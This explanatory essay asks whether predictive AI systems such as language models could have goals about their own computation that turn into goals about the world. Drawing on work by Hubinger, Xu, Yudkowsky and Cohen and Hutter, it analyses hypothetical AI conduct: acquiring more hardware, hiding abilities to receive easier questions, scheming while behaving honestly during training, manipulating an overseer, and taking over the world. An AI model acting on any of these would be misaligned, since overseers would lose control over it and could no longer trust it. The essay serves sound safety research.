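# Goals about computation and goals about the world in predictive AI systems

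## What a predictor is and what it might optimize inside itself

A predictive AI system is trained to assign probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. The best-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and are first trained to predict text. To predict well, a system may have to manage its own processing, for instance by working out which parts of a long document are relevant to the next word. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this could amount to having a goal, and about whether such a goal could ever become a preference about the world outside the computer.

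### Learning to predict

A *predictor* is a system trained to assign high probability to what comes next in its data. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training text already contains the next token, so developers can score the model by *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

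Suppose a text reads "The forecast for tomorrow is" and the next word is "rain". A model that gave "rain" a probability of 0.8 incurs a loss of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A model that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.30. Now suppose that in many such texts the next word is "rain" 80% of the time and "sun" the rest. A model that always gives "rain" 0.8 averages a loss of 0.50, while one that always gives it 0.99 averages 0.93, because its loss is very high when the next word is "sun". A model gets the lowest average loss by giving the true frequencies.

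The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass*. After a batch of forward passes, the training program uses *gradient descent*: it calculates which small change to each weight would have lowered the log loss, and makes those changes. The rules the finished network follows come from whatever weights turned out to predict well during training, and nobody writes them down.

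A predictor can contain a good deal of knowledge and computation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model needs some version of long multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and needs the rules of chess to continue a wide range of chess games.

The systems people use every day have had more training after learning to predict. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents (systems trained to earn a reward) that a penalty keeps close to a "purely predictive" base model. The base model is the predictor in the strict sense.

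### Optimized to predict, or optimizing for something

A predictor doesn't necessarily "want" low log loss just because training selected for it. Most of the vocabulary for explaining this comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which separates what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. The paper's example is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in a bottle, so the cap is a product of optimization, but it doesn't search for anything itself. The paper places most image-classifying networks in the same category.

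Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through a set of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights, as does a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. If gradient descent produces a network that runs its own search, that network is also an optimizer, and its objective may differ from that of gradient descent. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of *meta*. They argued from theory, not examples, and described their work as speculative.

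Good behavior in training cannot show which kind of system has emerged. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described a model that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. A model that heads for exits behaves the same as one that heads for green arrows until someone puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze. Similarly, a predictor with low log loss on its training text might have no objective at all, an internal search that aims at accuracy, or an internal search that aims at something that only correlated with accuracy during training.

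Why would training produce a search at all, when it could produce a large stock of good rules? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate solutions. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own solution. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of them. Training must spread the remainder over all N situations, while the network can aim its own x bits at whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives

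(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. To put illustrative numbers on this, let every bit of built-in search cost training ten bits. Adding one bit of search then gains 1 and loses 10/N. With five kinds of situation the trade is a bad one (a loss of 2 for a gain of 1), and with a thousand it is excellent.

Internet text is among the most varied data available, which on this model favors search. But a forward pass allows only limited computation, and Hubinger and colleagues expect any pressure toward fast computation to favor ready-made rules. They also concede that the model rests on questionable simplifications. Even if the model is right, it covers only whether a network would search, not what goal the search would serve.

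A mesa-optimizer is a whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a little agent inside it. Much of the argument about predictors concerns something smaller, an *inner optimizer*, which is a part of a trained network that itself searches among options and picks those that score well on some criterion. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use the term *subagent* for an inner optimizer described as having a goal, available actions and beliefs about what those actions do. Calling something a subagent is a much stronger claim than calling it an inner optimizer, because a network could search for the best reading of an ambiguous sentence without holding any beliefs about the effects of searching.

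### Two forecasters

A shipping company asks a forecaster for the probability that dockworkers will strike before Friday, and gives her ten minutes. She could read the union's latest statement, look up how often votes like last week's have ended in a strike, or try to find out how much money is in the strike fund. She doesn't have time for all three, so she starts with whatever seems most likely to improve her estimate. If it has stopped changing after six minutes, she stops early. All these choices serve her goal of improving her own estimate, and she doesn't mind whether the dockworkers strike.

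A second forecaster wants the strike to happen, perhaps because he owns shares in a rival port. He may know what she knows and reason about the union just as well, but he uses that knowledge to look for ways to cause the strike, such as a well-timed leak to the newspapers.

Her goal is a *goal about computation*, a preference over one's own internal states or processing, such as a more accurate estimate. His is a *goal about the world*, a preference over states of affairs outside oneself. The two are usually easy to tell apart. But suppose she has already put 95% on a strike and then notices that she could provoke one, which would make her forecast come out right. Whether this tempts her depends on whether she wants the best estimate the evidence allows by the deadline or a match between her number and the event. It also depends on whether she thinks of intervening at all. Human forecasters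 also have salaries and reputations, which usually tie their wish to be accurate to the world from the start, but a trained network need not have any such ties.

The first forecaster's choices have counterparts in a machine. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, was writing about a hypothetical superintelligence that only answers questions, and replied to people who thought it would need no goals. Such a system, Yudkowsky wrote, "needs goals in order to decide how to think": it has to plan what to learn, condense what it takes in, and pick an answer out of all possible responses. For a predictor, the choices at issue are these:

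- What to attend to. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer calculates how much every earlier token should contribute to the processing of the current one.
- How long to compute. A standard forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so this choice arises mainly in systems that can repeat a step or write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.
- Which hypothesis to develop. A text that opens with a body in a library could be a detective novel, a parody or a police report, and each would continue differently.
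- How to refine an estimate. A network can form a rough guess in its early layers and improve it in later ones, much as a numerical method closes in on the solution of an equation.

A network can do all of these things without containing an optimizer. A learned formula can produce an attention pattern that directs the processing well, but like a bottle cap, it does its job without searching over options. The network would be optimizing if it compared several ways of proceeding and kept the one it expected to give the most accurate result. Yudkowsky's essay moves quickly from the need for well-directed thinking to the presence of a goal. That step needs more care, because the good direction may have come entirely from gradient descent.

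### The predictor and the characters it predicts

Goals are harder to discuss in language models because the text they predict is full of people with goals. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued with David putting his own ambitions first and writing a lukewarm reference. It could hardly have written this without representing what David wants, but the wish for the job is still David's. Just as a novelist can write a convincing poisoner without wishing anyone dead, a predictor can produce a character who plots and deceives without itself preferring any outcome.

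Marks and colleagues extend this to chatbots. On their account, later training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. They are unsure whether anything behind the character has aims of its own, and they lay out a range of views. At one end, the network is like a neutral operating system that runs the characters, and only the characters have goals. At the other end, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

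One of their experiments bears on where preferences enter. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message, written as if by a user, that broke off just before the result of a coin flip. Heads meant a task the model tends to prefer, a probability problem about dice, and tails meant one it strongly disprefers, a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The lean toward the preferred task persisted across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model, which had learned only to predict, typically put about 50% on each side.

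So the bias toward a favored outcome seems to have come from the later training. The result doesn't show whether the bias belongs to the network or to the Assistant character, whose tastes may be influencing the user's lines. It is also weak evidence about goals concerning computation, because a base model would put 50% on each side of a fair coin whether it had a goal of predicting accurately or no goals at all.

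The question of whether goals are about computation or about the world concerns the predictor's own goals, if it has any, and not those of David or the Assistant. The two are connected because a network that predicts people who plan may need to contain some machinery for planning.

### From managing a computation to managing the world

*Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes running an internal search from steering the environment. Any argument that goals about computation lead to goals about the world has to explain how a system gets from one to the other. A program that solves large scheduling problems runs a powerful search but doesn't steer its surroundings, while a very simple reinforcement learning agent may steer its environment reliably without any internal search. Skalse then quotes a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which a problem-solving program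 plans its own search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. The program finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt it. Skalse objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how the program gets from organizing its search to acting on the world.

A commenter on the post accepted that a search program won't generally rewrite itself into an agent, but pointed out that gradient descent can rewrite it into one. Training might first produce a system that only searches, and later one that acts on its surroundings. So a system with a goal about computation could come to act on the world in two ways. It could keep that goal and act on the world because doing so serves it, or training could repurpose its machinery.

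Researchers disagree about whether a predictor that optimizes something about its own computation could develop a goal about the world, or end up serving one. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct an argument from Yudkowsky's essay that it could, because control over people and resources would help with almost any goal, including accurate prediction. They answer that the goal would stay inside the computation, since an inner optimizer that has only ever affected a calculation has no good reason to model its choices as affecting anything else. Others expect the network's abilities to matter more than its goal, because a network that has learned to plan in order to predict people who plan could use the same ability for ends unrelated to prediction.

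## How to state the difference precisely

The phrase "goal about computation" is imprecise. For instance, the first forecaster's wish for an accurate estimate could be a wish to reach the best estimate the evidence allows or a wish to have her number match the event. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) offers a detailed scheme for telling them apart.

### States, observations, actions and maps

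Xu and Hubinger start by drawing a line around the agent, which they call a Cartesian boundary. The name recalls Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. Outside the line are environmental states (E), the ways the world could be. Inside it are internal states (I), such as memories and estimates. Observations (O) cross the line inward, and actions (A) cross it outward. Four maps connect these objects:

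- *Observe* gives the observation that a state of the environment produces, as a camera turns a scene into an image.
- *Orient* gives the agent's new internal state, based on the observation and its old internal state.
- *Decide* gives the action the agent takes in a given internal state.
- *Execute* gives the environmental state that follows from an action.

At each time step, the environment is in state e and the agent is in internal state i. The agent takes the action a = decide(i), and *execute* determines the new environmental state e′, which may depend partly on chance. The agent then receives an observation o of e′, and *orient* combines o with i to produce the next internal state.

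The four sets of objects, together with *observe*, *orient* and *execute*, make up a *Cartesian world model*. Xu and Hubinger built it from a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty by removing the reward and adding internal states. They mean it to describe how an agent pictures its situation, which may differ from its actual situation.

The agent also has a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The scheme sorts agents by what this function rates. A "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, rates environmental states. A "meditation bot" that cares only about inner peace rates internal states. A game-playing program may rate observations, if it values seeing a high score, and a "twitch-bot" that wants only to twitch rates actions. Mixtures are common. For example, many people value both the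 state of the world and their own happiness.

Accurate prediction is a goal about actions and observations together, although it looks like a goal about internal states. Log loss compares the probability a predictor outputs, which is an action, with the token that comes next, which is an observation. A predictor can therefore achieve low log loss either by giving better probabilities or by getting easier text.

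A purely internal version has a different problem. A system that simply preferred to be confident could raise its confidence to 99% without looking at any evidence. Xu and Hubinger point out that agents with goals about internal states can generally take this kind of shortcut, much as a person who cared only about feeling happy could put wires in their brain.

People usually call an estimate accurate when it matches the probability that the available evidence supports. Accuracy in this sense concerns the system's map from evidence to answer more than any particular state.

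### Choosing an action or choosing a function

Xu and Hubinger call an agent *consequential* if it values environmental states, internal states, observations or actions, and picks each action by what will follow from it. A *structural* agent values the maps themselves. It considers every *decide* function it could have, scores each one together with its world model C, and does whatever the best function prescribes for its present internal state:

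decide\* = the function that maximizes U(C + decide)

a = decide\*(i)

A consequential system and a structural system can both aim for a human overseer's approval. The consequential system looks for the action that will bring the most approval, which might be persuading the overseer that the system is conscious and deserves a reward. The structural system looks for the function that the overseer would rate most highly. Open manipulation doesn't help it, because the overseer would rate a manipulative function poorly, but it could still choose a function that only looks safe.

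A structural predictor would aim to be the function that turns each text into the probabilities the evidence supports. Xu and Hubinger find that such a predictor can still have an incentive to get easier text, even though this goal seems to remove it. The predictor has to average over possible inputs to measure how close it is to the function it aims to be, and those inputs depend partly on how it responds. (What people type into a search engine depends on what they have learned it can find.) It might therefore hide its abilities so that people ask it only easy questions. Xu and Hubinger suggest an agent that treats whatever input it has received as certain, as if no other input had been possible, but they leave open how to get an agent to reason like that.

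A structural agent controls only its own *decide* function. If it has a preference about *orient*, such as interpreting its observations well, all its options score the same, so the preference has no effect. But an agent could have a structural goal and still choose actions by their consequences, in this case their effects on its own maps. Rewriting its source code might improve *orient*, and stopping people from rewriting the code might protect the improvement.

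Xu and Hubinger conclude that such an agent, unless it cares only about the immediate present, would "take over the world to securely achieve" the structure it prefers. They don't spell out the reasoning, but it can be reconstructed. The agent's structure depends on hardware that people can switch off or sell, and people can also retrain the agent. If the agent cares about its structure next year, controlling those people is useful to it, even though its goal is only about itself.

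That claim assumes an idealized agent that compares every available action, sees a route to taking over, and considers a small gain in security worth the effort and risk of the attempt. None of this follows from having a structural goal. The argument shows only that a goal can be entirely about the agent's own workings and still give it reasons to act on the world.

The exception for agents that care only about the present concerns an agent's *horizon*, which is how far into the future its goal counts results. Here, an agent is *myopic* if its utility function gives no weight to anything after the current step. Xu and Hubinger think safe agents may need to be myopic, but they don't claim that myopia is enough. They write that a consequential agent with a short horizon would still take over if it could do so fast enough.

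### Why behavior rarely reveals the type of goal

In one of their examples, a woman called Alice cares about the state of the world. She learns about the world only through her observations, so an onlooker could claim that she cares only about those observations. Her refusal to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation seems to refute this, but the onlooker can reply that she intensely dislikes the observation of entering it. The onlooker could similarly claim that she cares only about her internal states, and explain her refusal to take drugs by saying she can't stand the state of having decided to take them.

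An agent's behavior is a list of what it does in each situation, and for almost any agent, utility functions over quite different objects can produce the same list. There are a few artificial exceptions. Suppose the entire environment is one switch, which the agent can flip or leave alone. If the agent flips the switch at every opportunity, it isn't pursuing a preference about the switch's position, because an agent with such a preference would stop once the switch was in the right place. Even this example assumes that the agent isn't indifferent between the two positions.

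The same difficulty arises in training. Xu and Hubinger note that rewarding an agent for actions people approve of is indistinguishable from rewarding it for creating situations in which people approve of its actions. The goal the agent learns depends on what sort of network gradient descent tends to find.

They offer a standard of simplicity instead of a behavioral test. Alice is most naturally described as caring about the world, because every other description needs a special dislike to explain away the evidence. They compare this to deterministic and nondeterministic automata, two kinds of abstract machine in computer science. Any nondeterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent, but it is usually exponentially larger. So it makes sense to call a machine nondeterministic when that is the shorter description.

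The standard doesn't always give an answer. A thermostat has one internal state for each temperature reading, so saying it aims at a reading is as simple as saying it aims at an internal state. A language model is similar, since a given text produces the same internal activity on every forward pass, apart from small numerical differences.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on a model of the world, and derive bounds on how well anyone could predict its behavior in new settings from its past behavior alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that observers who already know an agent's goal can infer its world model from its competent behavior. If they know neither, they can't recover both without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and world model fit the same behavior.

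Better experiments could, in principle, solve the problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which experiments could identify a goal. The agent would have to perfectly maximize its utility and generalize to new environments, and the observer would need full information and the freedom to design those environments. Trained networks don't optimize or generalize perfectly, so the paper also extracts the model's internal representation of its surroundings and its plans during a navigation task.

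Xu and Hubinger also recommend looking inside the network, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or from a network's internal activity. One of their reasons is that goals can always be divided more finely. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it now and eat it later. A researcher who trains a classifier to detect goals in a network's activity has to settle such questions beforehand, by choosing which systems count as examples.

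This objection is serious for anyone who wants to find the single correct description of a predictor's goal. It is weaker against narrower questions, such as whether a system would accept a worse prediction now to make better ones later. Two goals that look identical in ordinary use may lead to different choices in that situation, and those choices are what matter for safety.

### A boundary that isn't really there

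Xu and Hubinger admit that their framework assumes a separation between agent and environment that doesn't exist in reality. A predictor's internal states are electrical signals in chips, so a preference about those states is physically a preference about a small part of the world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) start from this lack of separation and survey how hard it is to define good reasoning for an agent that is made of modifiable parts and has to fit its model of the world inside that same world.

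Xu and Hubinger expect that an agent with a structural goal would remain capable if it discovered that the boundary isn't real, just as humans could still act after learning that they were made of atoms. They are less sure about its goal. If the agent came to think of itself as the whole universe, a preference about its own *decide* function would become a preference about environmental states. The agent might also start to treat "become a different type of agent" as one of its available actions.

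Engineers do build a kind of boundary into AI systems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents based on language models as a learned core joined to an engineered program, which passes text to and from the core and turns some of it into actions such as running code. A bare predictor has an even narrower interface, which takes in tokens and returns probabilities. But the design sets this kind of boundary, and a developer can quickly move it by connecting the model to a new tool.

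An optimizer's choices depend on its *action model*, which is its representation of what its actions can affect. An inner optimizer's action model might omit effects that the optimizer has on the world, or include powers that it doesn't have.

### Performing inference and wanting to perform it

Ross Nordby, who writes about AI safety as porby, distinguishes a system that performs Bayesian inference (revising probabilities in light of evidence) from one that wants to perform it. The two could give identical answers to every question. According to Nordby, the observable difference is *instrumental behavior*, which means doing something because it helps reach a further goal. A system that wants to perform inference might try to do as much of it as possible, in the extreme case by consuming the universe, while a system that merely performs inference would make no effort to do more.

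A reader asked how anyone could detect a system that wants something but behaves in all circumstances as if it didn't. Nordby replied that such a system wouldn't count as wanting it in the relevant sense, and conceded that this makes it more or less true by definition that the difference is observable.

The test is informative only when the system has an opportunity to act instrumentally. Even then, a negative result is ambiguous. Suppose a predictor could get a faster computer and doesn't. It may have no goal, it may have a goal that covers only the current prediction, so that a computer next week wouldn't help with it, or it may not represent its outputs as a way of getting a computer. Putting numbers on the choice makes these possibilities easier to separate.

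### What one more step of thinking is worth

The numbers come from *rational metareasoning*, the study of how a system with limited time should choose what to think about. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they can be expected to improve a decision. Good applied this to chess, where a program has to decide which lines of play to examine before it decides which move to play. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a formal theory of that first decision in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

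Their central quantity is the *value of computation*, the expected improvement in a result from one more step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. In the version that looks only one step ahead, as Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, present it, the value of a computation c to a system with beliefs b is

VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here U(b) is the system's expected performance if it stops computing and acts on its current beliefs b, and E[U(b′)] is its expected performance if it first runs the computation, which changes those beliefs to b′. The cost is usually the time or energy the computation uses.

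The theory yields a simple procedure, which *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) applies to the board game Othello. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive value, then makes the best move it has found. It won six games to two against a standard program that searched six moves deep, and it examined about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million.

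Hay and colleagues observe that a system that looks only one step ahead tends to stop thinking too early, because changing its mind often takes more than one computation. If two halves of a torn note answer a question only when read together, neither half is worth anything alone, so the system will read neither. Callaway and colleagues tested this on a task in which a program predicts a yes/no outcome and takes a penalty for each piece of evidence it gathers. Their method, which learned to take account of later steps, scored about 20% better on average than the one-step rule, over the range of penalties where gathering more than one piece of evidence was worthwhile. How far ahead a system looks therefore matters even when it is thinking about a single question.

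On this theory, thinking has no value of its own. Hay and colleagues prove that the best possible strategy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility subtracted for each computation. If knowing the answer for certain is worth 1 and each computation subtracts 0.1, the average can't exceed ten. A system that follows the theory stops when the expected benefit of more computation no longer exceeds the utility subtracted for it, unlike Nordby's system, whose goal is to do as much inference as possible.

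Callaway and colleagues also assume that computations have no external effects. This assumption builds the Cartesian boundary into their model, and it fails for many current AI agents. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses metareasoning to manage agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Such an agent may have to act on the screen to get a new observation, and a tool that returns information may also click buttons.

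Even computations that stay inside the system can cause trouble. In *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider a predictor that outputs exactly the right predictions and has to manage its own cognitive resources. It might search for an algorithm to solve a subproblem, then find and run one that has harmful aims of its own.

### The faster processor

Suppose an inner optimizer has to answer a yes/no question and initially assigns 50% probability to each answer. Its expected log loss starts at 1 bit.

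The optimizer can run two checks. Check A would leave it 90% sure of one answer or the other, which gives an expected loss of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

Check B would leave the optimizer with only 70% confidence, for an expected loss of 0.881. Each check adds a penalty of 0.1 bits for the effort. The net benefit is therefore 1 − 0.469 − 0.1 = 0.431 for Check A and 1 − 0.881 − 0.1 = 0.019 for Check B, so the optimizer runs A first.

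The system can now also obtain a faster processor, at a penalty of 5. The processor would come too late for the present question, but it would cut the expected loss on each of the next 100 questions from 0.469 to 0.1.

| Option | Reduction in loss that the optimizer counts | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 0.531 | 0.1 | 0.431 |
| Check B | 0.119 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| Processor, counting only the present question | 0 | 5 | −5 |
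| Processor, counting all 100 later questions | 36.9 | 5 | 31.9 |

An optimizer that counts only the present question has no use for the processor, while one that counts all 100 values it far more than any check. Both aim for accurate answers. A horizon of fourteen questions is enough to make the processor worthwhile. The horizon can also be gradual, with each question given less weight than the one before. The processor is worth −1.7 if the weight falls by 10% each time, and about 2.0 if it falls by 5%.

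The case where only the present question counts corresponds to an assumption in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper assumes a predictor that makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier. It argues that such a predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions. This argument doesn't settle whether training produces such predictors.

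The action model can also change the result. An optimizer might count all 100 questions but assume its choices affect only the calculation it is part of. Then it doesn't consider getting a processor, so it never calculates the net saving of 31.9. If it does consider the option but is unsure whether the attempt would work, the expected saving before subtracting the 5 is 36.9 multiplied by the probability of success. Any probability above about 14% makes the attempt worthwhile, if a failed attempt adds the same 5. So the optimizer doesn't need to be confident that it can affect the world. One of the main disputes is over what a subagent inside a predictor would believe about its actions.

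What the goal is about also matters. Suppose that, by accepting the same extra loss of 5, the optimizer could make the answers to the next 100 questions obvious, reducing the expected loss on each from 0.469 to zero. If its goal is low loss, this gives a net reduction of 41.9, even more than the processor does. If its goal is to answer whatever questions it gets as well as the evidence allows, and it treats the questions as given, as Xu and Hubinger propose, it gains nothing from easier questions but might still benefit from the processor.

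An optimizer whose goal was to get the dockworkers to strike might also try to take the processor, since a faster computer would help it plan. Taking the processor would be good evidence that a system has a goal, but it wouldn't show whether that goal is accuracy or a strike.

Saying that a predictor has a goal about its own computation is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. A useful description must also specify exactly what the goal is about, how far ahead it extends, and what the system treats its actions as affecting.

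## The case that a goal of accurate prediction turns outward

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. People have often proposed oracles as a safe alternative to AIs that act on their own. The best-known arguments that a predictor's goal would turn outward began as replies to that proposal. These arguments don't require the predictor to acquire a new goal, since it could take over other people's computers just to make its answers more accurate.

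### Why answering questions might take a goal

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that people think an oracle needs no goals because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. A person who says "7:30" when a stranger asks the time doesn't notice wanting anything. But the person did want to answer, and could do so only because they had bought a watch and learned as an infant to turn their head. People who imagine a machine answering questions overlook the same kind of background.

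The argument starts from the premise that almost every way of filling a computer's memory is useless, so something has to steer the computation toward the rare arrangements that contain a superintelligent answer. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI needs a goal of answering questions, and that this goal must give rise to subgoals: choosing efficient ways to solve problems, acquiring the necessary information and improving its own code. The AI can choose a method entirely within a computation, but acquiring information may involve the outside world, since the information could be in a filing cabinet or might not exist until someone runs an experiment.

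Yudkowsky accepts that readers may "quibble about terminology" but insists that the optimization has to be there. A later commenter on the essay thought the terminology mattered a lot, because a system without a goal has no subgoals, only subtasks. A toaster can only make toast, while a general problem-solver could make toast if given that goal. An observer who sees only the toast can't tell which machine made it.

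The same distinction applies to prediction. A network that has to choose between "is" and "are" might find the subject of the sentence, check whether it is plural, and raise the probability of the matching verb. That routine would never add "get more memory" as a subtask, whereas a system with the goal of choosing the right verb could add any subtask that helped.

The commenter has a good point about a finished network, which gradient descent has already shaped. But Yudkowsky was describing an oracle that keeps rewriting its own code, perhaps a billion times. Nobody trained it to make those particular changes, so the system itself must contain the criterion for choosing between them. His argument is therefore much stronger for a self-improving AI than for a predictor whose weights stay fixed after training.

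Another commenter, Shane, proposed an oracle that would take in data, update an enormous probability distribution and stop. Shane compared it to GZIP, a program that compresses files, since anything that predicts data well can also compress it. Yudkowsky replied that if the machine searched through arbitrary programs for the best predictors, it might find one that predicts well because it contains a self-improving AI or has broken into other computers over the internet. Shane had a much simpler method in mind, but guessed that its basic form couldn't work out Newton's laws. Yudkowsky didn't count such a machine as an oracle.

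Language models fall somewhere between these two machines. Gradient descent searches a huge space of possible networks, and the networks it finds can use Newton's laws. But each forward pass is a fixed-length calculation that returns probabilities.

### The argument in five steps

Cohen and Hutter cite the 2008 essay as the source of what they call the *Attention Director Argument*. Their version, slightly reworded, runs as follows:

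1. Learning to imitate people means learning to predict what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires choices about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Those choices must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. For most goals, the best plan is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and then devote all available resources to the goal.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognize this and do it.

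Cohen and Hutter had to fill in gaps to get this far. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't discuss imitation or make any claim as sweeping as step 4. It comes closest in an aside about a badly built oracle that fills the universe with "tiny users asking tiny questions" that are easy to answer. Much of the essay explains why a programmer couldn't simply forbid an oracle to affect the world. Even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects very slightly, so an AI ordered to have no effects at all could not comply.

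Few people would dispute steps 1 and 2. The disagreement about goals and subtasks is over step 3. Steps 4 and 5 extend the argument from the computation to the world, and Cohen and Hutter argue against both.

Step 4 is a general claim about planning that researchers call *instrumental convergence*: very different goals give reasons to seek the same things, such as resources and safety from interference. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an oracle whose goal is to increase the number of correct predictions it has made. An invading army of robots might switch it off and recycle its parts, so the oracle would have reason to stop the army by any means available.

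That example depends on the running total. If the oracle's goal covered only its current prediction, the army would matter only if it arrived before the oracle finished. "Most goals" in step 4 therefore has to mean most goals with a long horizon, and steps 1 to 3 don't establish that the attention director's goal has a long horizon.

Step 5 also requires the attention director's action model to include people and computers, not just calculations. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't explain how that would happen, but other writers have tried to.

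### From choosing calculations to taking computers

In the discussion under the essay, a commenter called Vladimir wondered why a complicated program on an ordinary PC is as harmless as a rock, while some kinds of AI would try to compute outside their box. Vladimir's "best semitechnical guess" was that the dangerous kind models the world well enough to see its machine and the surrounding environment as parts of one computational process. On this view, running the algorithm inside the box is just one way to use matter to compute the answer, and using more matter might be more efficient. Shane found this intuitive and worried that the line between the two kinds of system might be very thin.

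*Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case. An oracle might work out that it could answer a question more accurately by turning all matter outside its box into *computronium* (matter arranged for computing), which would kill everything alive.

The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022) tries to explain how training could produce a predictor that is a *consequentialist*, meaning a system that pursues its objective by any route it can find, without ruling out whole categories of action. The post points out that a capable predictor already makes thousands of decisions per second about how to manage its own computation, and that training has made them all serve accurate prediction. If the predictor became able to hack its own hardware to get more resources, the natural way to generalize would be to use that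 ability for the same purpose. The post offers this as a default assumption, not a confident forecast.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes the kind of reasoning this would take. A chess move can win a game, the game can win a tournament, and the prize money can rent a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. Arbital suggests that a system that can follow such chains across domains starts to be a consequentialist about the real world.

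But a system that can follow a chain doesn't necessarily have the first step among its options. A chess program could store a flawless account of bribery and still never bribe an opponent, because it picks from a list of legal moves. Likewise, a language model can predict a detailed paragraph about hacking even if hacking isn't among the options its attention mechanism chooses between. The 2022 post assumes that new abilities become new options for the part of the system that manages the computation, and this assumption needs the most defending.

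In the comments, a critic argued that gradient descent would remove any such tendency early on. Suppose part of a network makes a slightly worse prediction now to make later ones easier. Because the training data are fixed, the later predictions don't get easier, and the worse prediction counts against that part of the network. The post's author replied that a weak system would be unable to scheme, and that a strong one would hold off on scheming and predict honestly during training.

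The critic answered first that a clumsy planner, which sometimes guesses wrong about whether it is in training, will emerge before one that can always tell, and gradient descent will correct the clumsy one. Second, a network that predicts well in training but crashes with an error message as soon as people start using it would fit the training data as well as the scheming one. Nobody expects the crashing network, so anyone who expects the scheming one needs a further reason. The author conceded not knowing which kind of network training would favor.

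The critic's argument covers only predictors that give up accuracy now for accuracy later. If a network could get more computing power for the prediction it was already making, its loss would fall, and gradient descent would strengthen whatever caused the drop. The training signal would not prevent this, but the hardware and software seem to, because they fix the number and order of steps in an ordinary forward pass.

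The post also says that a predictor that cares only about its current prediction has no reason to arrange the future. A commenter pointed out that the current prediction might take a long time to make. An oracle could begin an answer, wait for a second AI to be built and take over the world, and then finish the answer. The author, who had assumed that nobody would read an answer before it was complete, agreed. Caring only about the current prediction therefore gives a predictor a very short horizon when the prediction is a single token, but a week-long horizon when it is a report that takes a week to write.

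### The ladder of actions

Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a hidden attention director. Branwen argues against a 2011 suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and people decide whether to take it. Such a *tool AI* only provides information, while an *agent AI* acts.

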